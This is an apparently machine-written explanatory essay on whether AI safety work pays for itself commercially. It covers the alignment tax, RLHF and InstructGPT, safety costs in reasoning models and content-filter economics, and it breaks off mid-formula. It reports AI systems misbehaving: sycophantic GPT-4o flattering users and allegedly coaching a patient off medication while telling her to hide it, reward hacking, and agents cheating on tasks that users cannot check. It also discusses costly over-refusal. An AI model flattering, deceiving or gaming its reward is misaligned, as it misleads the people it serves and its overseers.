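# When AI safety work has paid for itself commercially, when it has not, and what this implies for automated AI research

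## What does it mean for safety work to pay for itself?

AI safety work is the research, engineering and monitoring that developers do to keep AI systems from causing harm, either through the systems' own errors or through misuse. It pays for itself commercially when the developer ends up with more money than it would have had with the same system and no safety work. Some safety work pays for itself because customers prefer the result. Other safety work protects people who will never buy anything from the developer, so no sales cover its cost. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research inside the companies that build them, and precautions there can slow the research even when no outside customer has asked for them.

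In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the developer fits a second model (the reward model) to their choices, then trains the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A safeguard classifier is a separate model or detector that screens inputs, outputs or a model's internal activity for misuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard treats as harmful, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, including before any public release.

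### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term alignment tax, or safety tax, for the extra cost, lost capability or lost time of making an AI system safe, compared with an equivalent system without the safety work. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in August 2019, crediting the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), the published version of the talk, gives two ways to deal with it. One is to pay the tax, by persuading developers to bear it or helping them coordinate so that nobody loses out by bearing it. The other is to reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing ones alignable.

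The *Alignment Tax* entry on the forum LessWrong treats a tax of zero as the best case, since nobody would then have a reason to deploy the unaligned version. But the tax can also be negative, meaning that alignment improves performance. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic found both positive and negative taxes. They wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words, containing 14 fictional conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate, and tested models of different sizes on coding problems with and without it. Smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly reduced performance regardless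 of model size. A prompt is about the lightest intervention possible, and the researchers cautioned that more intensive ones might still carry a tax.

When safety work improves a product by more than it costs, the alignment tax is negative. The LessWrong essay *the case for a negative alignment tax* favors such techniques because even a developer who cares only about profit would have to adopt them. One reader pointed out that human raters in RLHF can reward answers for being both helpful and harmless, and suspected that dropping the harmlessness criterion wouldn't hurt the product. If so, RLHF as a whole could make money while its safety component lost some, which is a good reason to account for each component separately where the data allow it. Another reader noted that safety work may make AI more useful on average while dangerous AI remains easier to build than safe AI.

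There is also a mathematical version. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, found no formal definition in the literature and proposed one for the capability part of the cost. Young represents a model's internal state as a point in a space with many dimensions, and assumes that safety and each capability correspond to straight directions in that space. The tax rate is

τ = ‖P*v*‖²

where *v* is the safety direction, with length 1, and P*v* is its projection (its shadow) onto the subspace that the capability directions span. If τ is 0, training can move the model toward safety without disturbing any capability. If training can shift the internal state by at most a distance B, the largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is B√(1 − τ). With τ = 0.36, that is 80% of what an unconstrained shift would achieve.

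Young also derives a negative-tax case, in which a change that improves a capability points partly toward safety, so capability gains also bring safety gains. The rate τ alone cannot identify this case, because squaring removes the sign. The rate is 1 both when the safety direction runs directly against a capability and when the two directions coincide. Young reads τ = 1 as meaning that any safety gain requires a loss of capability, but this is true only in the first case, since in the second every safety gain brings a capability gain.

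### Four returns and five costs

Lost capability is only one line in a company's accounts. On the income side, safety work can return money by four routes:

- A better product. Customers buy more, or pay more, when a model follows instructions and makes fewer damaging errors.
- Permission to sell. A law, an insurer or a buyer's procurement rules may exclude products without certain safeguards, and the return is the profit on sales that the safeguards open up.
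- Avoided losses. These include lawsuits, fines, refunds and emergency repairs. Their value is the fall in the probability of each loss multiplied by its size.
- Reputation. Customers, recruits or investors may come to a developer because they trust it.

It is unclear how strong these returns are for AI. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) wrote that the usual incentives for product safety, which are market forces, liability law and regulation, appeared weaker for AI companies than in other industries. One reason is that buyers cannot easily tell how safe a complex model is, so they cannot adjust what they pay. The essay *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* grants some truth to the more hopeful view that people will spend whatever safety requires once they rely on AI for critical tasks, but argues that AI is moving faster than markets can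 adapt.

The costs of safety work include labor, compute, lost capability, false positives and delay. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike guessed from experience at OpenAI that developing InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of that cost does not depend on the model's size, so a developer with large sales can spread it over more revenue. But the compute cost of a classifier that runs on every request grows with use.

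Leike also proposed measuring lost capability by how much extra compute the safer model needs to match the old performance. If the model has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. In Leike's other example, a tenth of tasks require four answers and the rest require one. Leike counts this as a 40% tax, but the total is 130% of the original compute, so the tax is 30%.

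False positives cost money because customers who cannot get legitimate work done may go elsewhere. Delay costs money when customers would have paid for the product sooner. Leike reported that collecting feedback, training and evaluating took about nine months for GPT-3, and that OpenAI could later get a pretty good model in three months by reusing code and data. A month's delay is expensive in markets where being first brings lasting advantages, though Askell and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that late entrants sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

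Put together, the net private value of a piece of safety work is

V = (Q + P + A + R) − (L + C + K + F + D)

where Q is the gain from a better product, P the profit from permission to sell, A avoided losses and R the value of reputation. The costs are labor (L), compute (C), lost capability (K), false positives (F) and delay (D). Every term is a difference from the same product without the safety work, over the same period. The false-positive term breaks down further:

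F = N × f × c

Here N is the number of harmless requests, f the share of them that the safeguard wrongly blocks, and c the average profit lost per wrongful block.

In an invented example, a company's AI assistant receives 500 million harmless requests a year, and the company adds a safeguard classifier. The classifier doesn't improve product quality, so Q is zero, but it wins contracts worth $6 million in profit from buyers who insist on screening. It also cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million incident from 5% to 1%, which is worth $2 million, and the company values the reputational gain at $1 million. Engineers cost $2 million, a 5% compute overhead on a $40 million running bill costs another $2 million, slightly worse answers cost $0.5 million, and a ten-day launch delay costs $1 million. One in 200 wrongful blocks leads a customer to cancel, which loses $200 in profit, so c is $1.

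| Invented example, $ million per year | 0.5% false positives | 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Labor, compute, lost capability, delay | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| False positives | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Net private value | +1.0 | −1.5 |

Raising the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.5% to 1% turns a profit into a loss, and the break-even rate is 0.7%. The result is so sensitive because the classifier screens every user's requests. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the company receives about 50,000 harmful requests a year, and even at the 0.5% rate it blocks 2.5 million harmless ones. The least reliable number in a real calculation would probably be c, since customers who leave seldom explain why.

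A positive V does not guarantee that a company will do the work, either. Askell and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper that a company has no commercial reason to invest in responsible development past the point where the same money would earn more elsewhere in development. For example, a company deciding on commercial grounds alone would fund a new feature that returns 30% before safety work that returns 5%.

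### When the people harmed are not the customers

V includes only what reaches the company. That may be enough for injuries to customers. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, note that well-functioning markets largely address these injuries, because people will pay extra for a product that is less likely to hurt them. Markets handle injuries to third parties less reliably. In Hay and Spier's model, a manufacturer chooses how much to spend on safety features, a user chooses how much care to take, and an accident does a fixed amount of damage to someone else. If the law makes users pay for the damage and they can afford to, they demand safe products and competing manufacturers supply them. If the damage exceeds what users own, they ignore the part they could never pay, so they demand too little safety and manufacturers underinvest in it.

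Somebody who jailbreaks a chatbot to plan an attack is an extreme version of the insolvent user, a customer who does not want the safeguard and could not pay for the damage. Hay and Spier propose making the manufacturer liable for whatever the user cannot pay. They show that this works when customers are alike, but that when customers differ, the resulting price rise can drive away safe customers faster than harmful ones. In that case, society may be better off holding only the users liable.

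Askell and colleagues (2019) observe that companies may give too little weight to catastrophic failures if the most they can lose is what they are able to pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 million a year.

The social value of safety work is its private value, plus the prevented harm to outsiders that the company would never have paid for, minus what blocked users lose beyond the company's lost profit, and minus any gains that merely came from rivals. In the invented example with 1% false positives, suppose the classifier spares strangers $20 million of harm and costs blocked users a further $2.5 million. Society then gains $16 million, even though the company loses $1.5 million. If all $7 million from new contracts and reputation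 came out of competitors' profits, the social gain would still be $9 million. Private value can also exceed social value. For example, a company might profit from protecting its brand by refusing sensitive medical questions, while people who needed the answers go without.

### The missing comparison and the label

All of these terms are differences from the same model, sold by the same company in the same months, without the safety work. Nobody observes that version because it doesn't exist. In an example from Leike's post, OpenAI launched the image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative restrictions, while its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer and saw wider adoption. Leike called the link between restrictions and lower adoption only a correlation, because the products differed in several other respects.

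Workplace safety inspections are a rare case with a proper comparison group. If inspectors go mainly to dangerous workplaces, inspected firms will have more injuries even when inspections work, and the usual statistical adjustments can produce highly inaccurate results, according to the *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014). *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided this problem by comparing 409 California workplaces that regulators had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, with no reduction in sales.

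An AI developer can copy part of this design by giving randomly chosen users different versions of a model. This can measure effects on usage and on complaints about refusals. It is of little use for measuring effects on rare disasters, and it can't measure effects on reputation because both groups of users are dealing with the same company. Comparing whole companies does not solve the problem. Studies of corporate social responsibility had found that responsible firms earned more, but McWilliams and Siegel (2000) showed in *Corporate social responsibility and financial performance* that these studies had left out spending on research and development. When they included it, the positive relation disappeared. AI companies with large safety teams may likewise have more money and more research talent of every kind.

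A company can also apply the word "safety" afterwards to work it did for profit. This is easy to do with benchmark scores, because many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capabilities, as *Safetywashing* (2024) found by comparing results across dozens of models. A developer who trains a bigger model may therefore report better safety scores, and higher revenue, without having done any distinct safety work. The label doesn't affect whether the work made money, but it matters a great deal when the case is used to make predictions about safety work that a developer would not otherwise have done. For that purpose, a budget or plan that called the work safety before launch is better evidence than an announcement made after the product had sold.

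## Did training on human feedback pay for itself?

RLHF is the clearest case of AI safety research becoming a commercial product. In 2022 OpenAI's alignment team used it to make a language model that people preferred to one more than 100 times its size. The leading developers have all adopted some version of RLHF. It very probably paid for itself, but most of the return seems to have come from teaching models to follow instructions. There is much less evidence that teaching them to refuse harmful requests has made money.

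The people who developed RLHF called it safety work long before it made any money. Paul Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions and train it toward the ones they rated highly. At OpenAI in 2017, Christiano and colleagues got a version working on simple simulated robots and Atari games. Their team finished a first project with language models in 2019, then trained models to summarize text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to the requests that OpenAI's customers were sending to its models, and the result was called InstructGPT. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave a later model with similar training a chat interface.

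### How the training works

InstructGPT's training had three steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors, known as labelers, wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

Second, the labelers ranked answers that models had written to about 33,000 prompts. They saw between four and nine answers at a time, so a single ranking gave up to 36 comparisons between pairs. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons, using the formula

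P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices that labelers actually made come out as probable as possible. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labelers whose choices had played no part in the fitting, the predictions were right about 70% of the time. That is close to the ceiling, since labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

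In the third step, the model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximize was

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the model after the first step. The second term is a penalty for drifting from that earlier model, and β sets its strength. If training makes an answer ten times as likely as before, the penalty is 2.3β. Developers need a penalty like this because the reward model only approximates what people like, and a model trained hard enough on its scores will produce answers that score well for the wrong reasons.

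### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The compute needed to run such models grows roughly in line with their size, so OpenAI could produce answers that people liked better at around a hundredth of the cost. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt containing examples. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often (21% of the time instead of 41%) on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt.

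OpenAI ran these comparisons itself, with contractors it had selected and instructed. But a separate group of labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. Ouyang and colleagues also worried that their test prompts favored InstructGPT, because users of an earlier version had written them, but they found much the same result on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. It is hard to dismiss a preference this large, although none of the labelers were spending their own money.

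InstructGPT's final training runs took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Leike's guess of 5–20% was for the total cost of development. One reader of *the case for a negative alignment tax* argued that safety work still carries a tax if the same money would have bought more capability elsewhere. InstructGPT avoided that tax too, at least by OpenAI's reckoning. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the kinds of task their customers had, further alignment of existing models was then a better investment than training larger ones.

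RLHF also made the model worse than GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on French-to-English translation, and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage. The researchers reduced these losses by having the model also practice predicting some of GPT-3's original training text during RLHF. This raised scores on all the affected tests, and labelers liked the answers just as much. HellaSwag scores ended up above GPT-3's, while DROP, SQuAD and translation scores remained somewhat below. Strengthening the drift penalty instead worked worse, because it lost much of the reward and never fully restored the scores.

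The most important detail for judging whether *safety* paid is what the labelers rewarded. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness first, even when a request was potentially harmful, and gave harmlessness priority only in the final evaluations. Unsurprisingly, the safety gains were patchy. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it was no better, and when asked for toxic text it was much more toxic than GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. In most cases the models did what the user asked even if that could cause harm. InstructGPT, the product that proved the commercial value of RLHF, was therefore more obedient and more truthful than GPT-3 but had hardly any training in refusal.

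Anthropic also trained its models to be harmless. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues, who reported that their alignment training improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. This fits the prompt experiment by Askell and colleagues, in which only the larger models gained, though both results come from the same company. Bai and colleagues found the pattern unsurprising, since larger models learn from fewer examples and forget less of what they already know. If the threshold holds generally, the alignment tax falls mainly on developers of small models, and research on small models will tend to overstate it.

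### A tax on reasoning

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a tax even in models with 32 billion parameters. These models write out a chain of reasoning before answering. Developers usually make such a model by training an ordinary one further on reasoning problems, which can make it less safe. Huang and colleagues tried to repair this damage in s1.1-32B by training it five times through a set of 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals.

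They compared refusals given immediately after a short, fixed line of thought with refusals from an existing dataset that had long chains of reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on three math and science tests, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
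| Then trained on long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before any reasoning training. A company would have paid for the reasoning training and got nothing from it. The safety training itself took only about ten minutes on eight high-end chips, so practically the only downside was lost capability. Training on long refusals reduced accuracy by 7 points, and the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions.

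Results varied a lot between models. On a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, training on long refusals lowered the score on a graduate-level science test by only 1 point, but it reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. On a third model, LIMO, the same data lowered the score by 8 points and did not improve safety, as harmful answers rose slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%.

These numbers are probably close to a worst case. Huang and colleagues trained the model to imitate fixed refusals instead of using RLHF, and their safety data contained no reasoning problems or harmless questions. Five rounds of training on nothing but refusals would likely make a model worse at mathematics. They also didn't use the remedy that had worked for InstructGPT, continuing to train on the old material alongside the new. They did not measure over-refusal. They note that DeepSeek described its final training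 stage as improving helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together, which is closer to what companies do.

Other researchers soon found ways to lower the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several of them. Some use safety examples written by a reasoning model, so that the new data resembles the model's own output. Another freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning and trains the model to refuse by changing only the rest. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method that starts with examples of reasoning about safety, then selects training questions of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for answers that a program can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such methods reduce the loss of general performance, but that a slight loss remains.

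Young's geometric theory offers one account of when the remaining loss is avoidable. If α is the angle between the safety direction and a capability direction, and B is again the limit on how far training can shift the model, then the most safety a developer can gain for a given change in capability is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Suppose the two directions partly conflict, with an angle of 120° between them. The developer can then gain 0.87B of safety with no change in capability (ΔC = 0). Reaching the maximum of B adds the last 13% of the safety but means giving up 0.5B of capability. If real models behave like this, a developer deciding on commercial grounds would stop near ΔC = 0, and whether that is safe enough would depend on how much harm the last 13% prevents.

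Young also splits the tax rate into two parts. One part exists because a model has to pack many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions, so some overlap by accident. Under Young's assumptions, this part is roughly the number of unrelated capabilities divided by the number of dimensions. With 400 such capabilities, it would be 10% in a model with 4,000 dimensions and 5% in a model with 8,000. The other part doesn't shrink as the model grows, because the safety goal and the capability draw on the same skill. Young's example is persuasive writing, which requires the same understanding of a reader's beliefs and emotions as manipulation.

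The accidental part could explain why Bai and colleagues saw the tax disappear in larger models. Huang and colleagues found heavy losses in reasoning, which Young attributes to an overlap between reasoning and safety. That explanation came after the fact, and the one-sided training data Huang and colleagues used explains the losses at least as well. No experiment has tested the theory. Young proposes measuring the tax on each task across different sizes of model in the same family, to see where it falls and where it levels off.

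### When users reward flattery

In all of these experiments, the developer decided what counted as a good answer. In April 2025, OpenAI gave users more say in this when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users reported that it would even support delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025).

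OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

User approval can tip training toward flattery even when it carries less weight than the main signal. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. In this invented example, training favors the flattering answer once user approval carries more than about 29% of the weight.

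OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of those run before launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch covered mostly direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because it scored well on the standard evaluations and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. An A/B test is the best evidence a company can normally get about whether a change pays, and this one favored the less safe version.

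OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's published specification for its models has a section against sycophancy. OpenAI has since said it will treat personality and behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

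OpenAI's account includes no figure for lost users or revenue, so we can only guess how much goodwill the company lost. Removing a model with a known safety problem also annoyed paying customers. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 to make way for GPT-5, so many users complained that it restored the model for paying subscribers within days and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. Some of those users may have missed the flattery, and others the writing style or a tool they were used to.

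The legal costs may be larger. On October 14, 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were not. The states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Focal News counts 33 coordinated private lawsuits against OpenAI in California (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). In another case, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure drug and told her to hide it from her doctors (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, 2026).

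These are allegations, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that at the start of December 2026 the families in San Francisco were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The April update can't account for all of the allegations, because it was live for only a few days, whereas OpenAI had offered GPT-4o since May 2024. If the plaintiffs win, avoided lawsuits will become a much larger part of the return on training models not to flatter or endanger their users.

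Hay and Spier's argument that markets largely take care of injuries to customers assumes that customers can recognize the danger, but the people in OpenAI's A/B test apparently enjoyed the version that was worse for them.

### The dispute over credit

*The case for a negative alignment tax* uses RLHF as its main example of safety work that paid for itself. RLHF made the outputs of leading models less toxic and made the models better at their tasks, and even companies with little interest in catastrophic risk adopted it. Critics in the AI safety community accept much of this but argue that if RLHF's main effect was to make AI profitable, then it was capability research and brought dangerous systems closer.

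Whether RLHF paid for itself depends largely on how much it contributed to ChatGPT's success. One critic told Christiano that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had advanced AI development as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. Christiano disagreed with both claims. He argued that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3, that ChatGPT was far easier for ordinary people to use, and that the public had not realized how good language models already were. He thought that supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that RLHF did not yet matter much commercially.

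Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations, and labelers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. The later steps of RLHF clearly helped, but demonstrations alone had already produced a large improvement over GPT-3, with about a twelfth of the computation that RLHF used. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which was notorious for threatening and insulting its users, and considered it commercially unviable. Outside observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, though nobody in the exchange had firm information about this. If the guess is right, average preference scores understate the value of RLHF, since a chatbot's worst conversations can hurt a company more than its typical ones help.

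Somebody would probably have developed RLHF even without safety researchers. Christiano argued that the more valuable it became, the more certain it was that people would build it for commercial reasons. If so, safety researchers can take credit, or blame, only for making it happen earlier. RLHF is then also weak evidence about whether companies will pay for safety techniques that they would not have developed for profit.

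Other critics say that RLHF hides faults, because training on human judgments removes behavior that looks bad and leaves bad behavior that looks fine. A company may then believe that its model is safer than it is. Christiano agreed that this can happen, but replied that developers can still study models that haven't been trained with RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to create realistic examples of models misleading their overseers. Without RLHF, he thought, companies would have covered up the same faults with cruder fixes. The GPT-4o update gives the critics some support, since the users who rated its answers were the people it was misleading. The problem took only two days to discover because flattery is easy to notice once thousands of people are comparing screenshots. Faults that are harder to see, such as agents cheating on tasks in ways their users can't check, could last much longer.

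Christiano still considers the early work on RLHF valuable, mainly because researchers have to implement basic solutions before they can study how those solutions fail, and because more ambitious proposals use the same components. His wild guess was that his involvement in RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT as a whole had brought it forward by one to four weeks, while the critic's estimate was closer to eight to sixteen. OpenAI's accounts would not record any of this acceleration as a cost. Christiano also warned against assuming that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment, and wanted researchers to justify each new project by arguing that it addresses an important way for AI systems to fail.

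## Does filtering content make or lose money?

Whether a content filter makes money depends mostly on who pays the company. Advertisers fund most social media, and some of them leave when their ads appear beside abuse, though abuse can help keep users on the site. People who pay for an AI product notice a filter mostly when it blocks something they wanted. The people a filter helps most may not be customers, such as a woman whose photo a stranger uploads to a chatbot, asking it to undress her. Developers can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data, but most of the commercial evidence concerns filters on what users ask for and see.

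### What toxic posts are worth to a platform

A platform funded by advertising needs people to view or click on as many ads as possible, which gives it a reason to show them whatever holds their attention (ProMarket, 2025). In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic posts hold people's attention. They recruited 742 people, mostly through ads on Twitter (now X), to install a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks without telling them. It hid any post or comment that a classifier scored above 0.3, where a score of 0.3 means roughly that three people in ten would call the text toxic. This removed about 7% of what the platforms would have shown that group.

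| Effect of hiding toxic text, per user per day | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −1.3 minutes (9%) | No significant change | −0.6 minutes (7%) |
| Ads seen | −2.3 (27%) | −0.5 (6%) | Not measured |

The ads lost over the whole experiment were worth only about $440. But at Facebook's 2022 US price of $6.72 per thousand ad views, losing 2.3 views a day comes to about $5.60 a year for each user like those in the experiment, which would be a large sum across a whole platform. To earn the same from 27% fewer ads, Facebook would have to charge 37% more per ad. Twitter would have to charge only about 6% more.

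Users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. That is about as much time as Facebook and YouTube lost combined. A platform that filters alone therefore loses some of its users' time to rivals that don't filter. If every platform had to filter, each would probably lose less.

The filter also reduced the average toxicity of users' own posts and comments by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, a benefit that no platform could charge for. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. But there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts than to read similar neutral ones. Posts that were only profane did not have this effect, and people found them more entertaining than the clean versions. A filter on hateful posts could therefore lower revenue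 while making users better off.

These results may overstate the long-run cost of filtering. Six weeks is too short to count the people who eventually quit a platform because of harassment, and each participant's browser filter cleaned up only that participant's feed. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a similar pattern on a TikTok-like platform in India. Users in its treatment group shared fewer toxic posts, but this was due more to viewing fewer posts overall than to becoming less inclined to share toxic ones.

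*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two larger trials in which filtering had no significant effect on how often people visited, how much they read or how much they wrote. Nextdoor, a social network that neighbors join under their real names and addresses, hid offensive content from randomly chosen members in 2022 and again in 2023–2024, with 100,000 participants in each trial. The first filter reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%, because it didn't act until someone complained. The second scored posts almost as soon as they appeared and reduced views of offensive ones by 95%.

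A likely explanation for the difference is that Nextdoor had little toxicity to remove. In the first trial, members without the filter viewed about 360 comments in a month, and other members had reported only two or three of these as hurtful or harmful. The browser extension, by contrast, hid about one item in 15. Weak statistics can't explain the difference, since the Nextdoor trials could reliably detect an effect less than half the size of the overall drop in engagement that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured. If low toxicity is the reason, filtering costs a platform little revenue when its users are mostly polite, but much more when they come for the arguments. Filtering also didn't earn Nextdoor anything, at least in the short run, because members with a cleaner feed visited no more often than the others.

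### When advertisers object

None of these experiments could measure how advertisers would respond to a cleaner platform. The best evidence comes from two occasions when advertisers decided moderation was too weak.

In March 2017, The Times of London reported that ads for well-known brands were running on extremist YouTube videos. The British government and companies including AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson suspended their advertising, and analysts at Nomura predicted that the suspensions could cost Google $750 million that year. YouTube promised more human reviewers, but many of its changes concerned where ads could appear. It gave advertisers more control over placement, and in January 2018 it began requiring channels to have 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year before they could earn money from ads.

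The boycott's damage is hard to see in YouTube's ad revenue, which Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported as $8.2 billion in 2017, $11.2 billion in 2018 and $15.1 billion in 2019. Procter & Gamble, one of the world's largest advertisers, resumed advertising on YouTube in 2018. These figures don't show whether revenue would have grown faster without the boycott or collapsed without the new rules on ads. Either way, the rules served advertisers. Small creators with harmless videos lost income, and people could still watch the videos that had lost their ads.

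Twitter's losses were much larger. It earned about $4.5 billion from advertising in 2021. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, cut its moderation staff and restored many banned accounts. In July 2023, Musk said ad revenue had fallen by about half. That November, Apple, Disney, IBM and other companies suspended advertising after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and the campaign group Media Matters showed that ads were running beside pro-Nazi content.

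Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suspect that advertisers don't respond very strongly to toxicity. They note that the average price of a thousand ad views on Twitter fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, but reached $2.23 in 2024. They also cite research in which advertisers did not know that their ads were running near misinformation. But revenue also depends on how many ads a platform sells. In 2025 the research firm eMarketer forecast that X's ad revenue would grow by 16.5% to $2.26 billion, about half the 2021 figure. The firm thought that some companies were advertising on X partly out of fear of retaliation. In 2024 X had sued several advertisers over the boycott, and Musk had since taken a role in the US government. The partial recovery is therefore weak evidence that advertisers had stopped caring about moderation.

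Hiding toxic posts reduced ad views by 6% in the browser experiment, whereas Twitter lost about half of its ad revenue after it relaxed moderation. This comparison probably overstates how much filtering was worth to Twitter, because Musk changed much else at the same time. The company laid off many of the people who sold its ads, and it launched a paid verification scheme that let pranksters impersonate large companies. Musk also publicly swore at advertisers who had left. Some of them were probably reacting to him more than to the posts on the site.

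### Where to set the threshold

Many AI products earn their money from subscriptions and usage fees instead of ads, so blocking too much is a more direct commercial problem for them. A typical filter estimates how likely each request is to be harmful and blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful and H what the company loses by answering a harmful request, while c is again the profit lost per wrongful block. Leaving aside the cost of running the classifier, blocking is the cheaper choice on average when

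pH > (1 − p)c, which is the same as p > c / (c + H)

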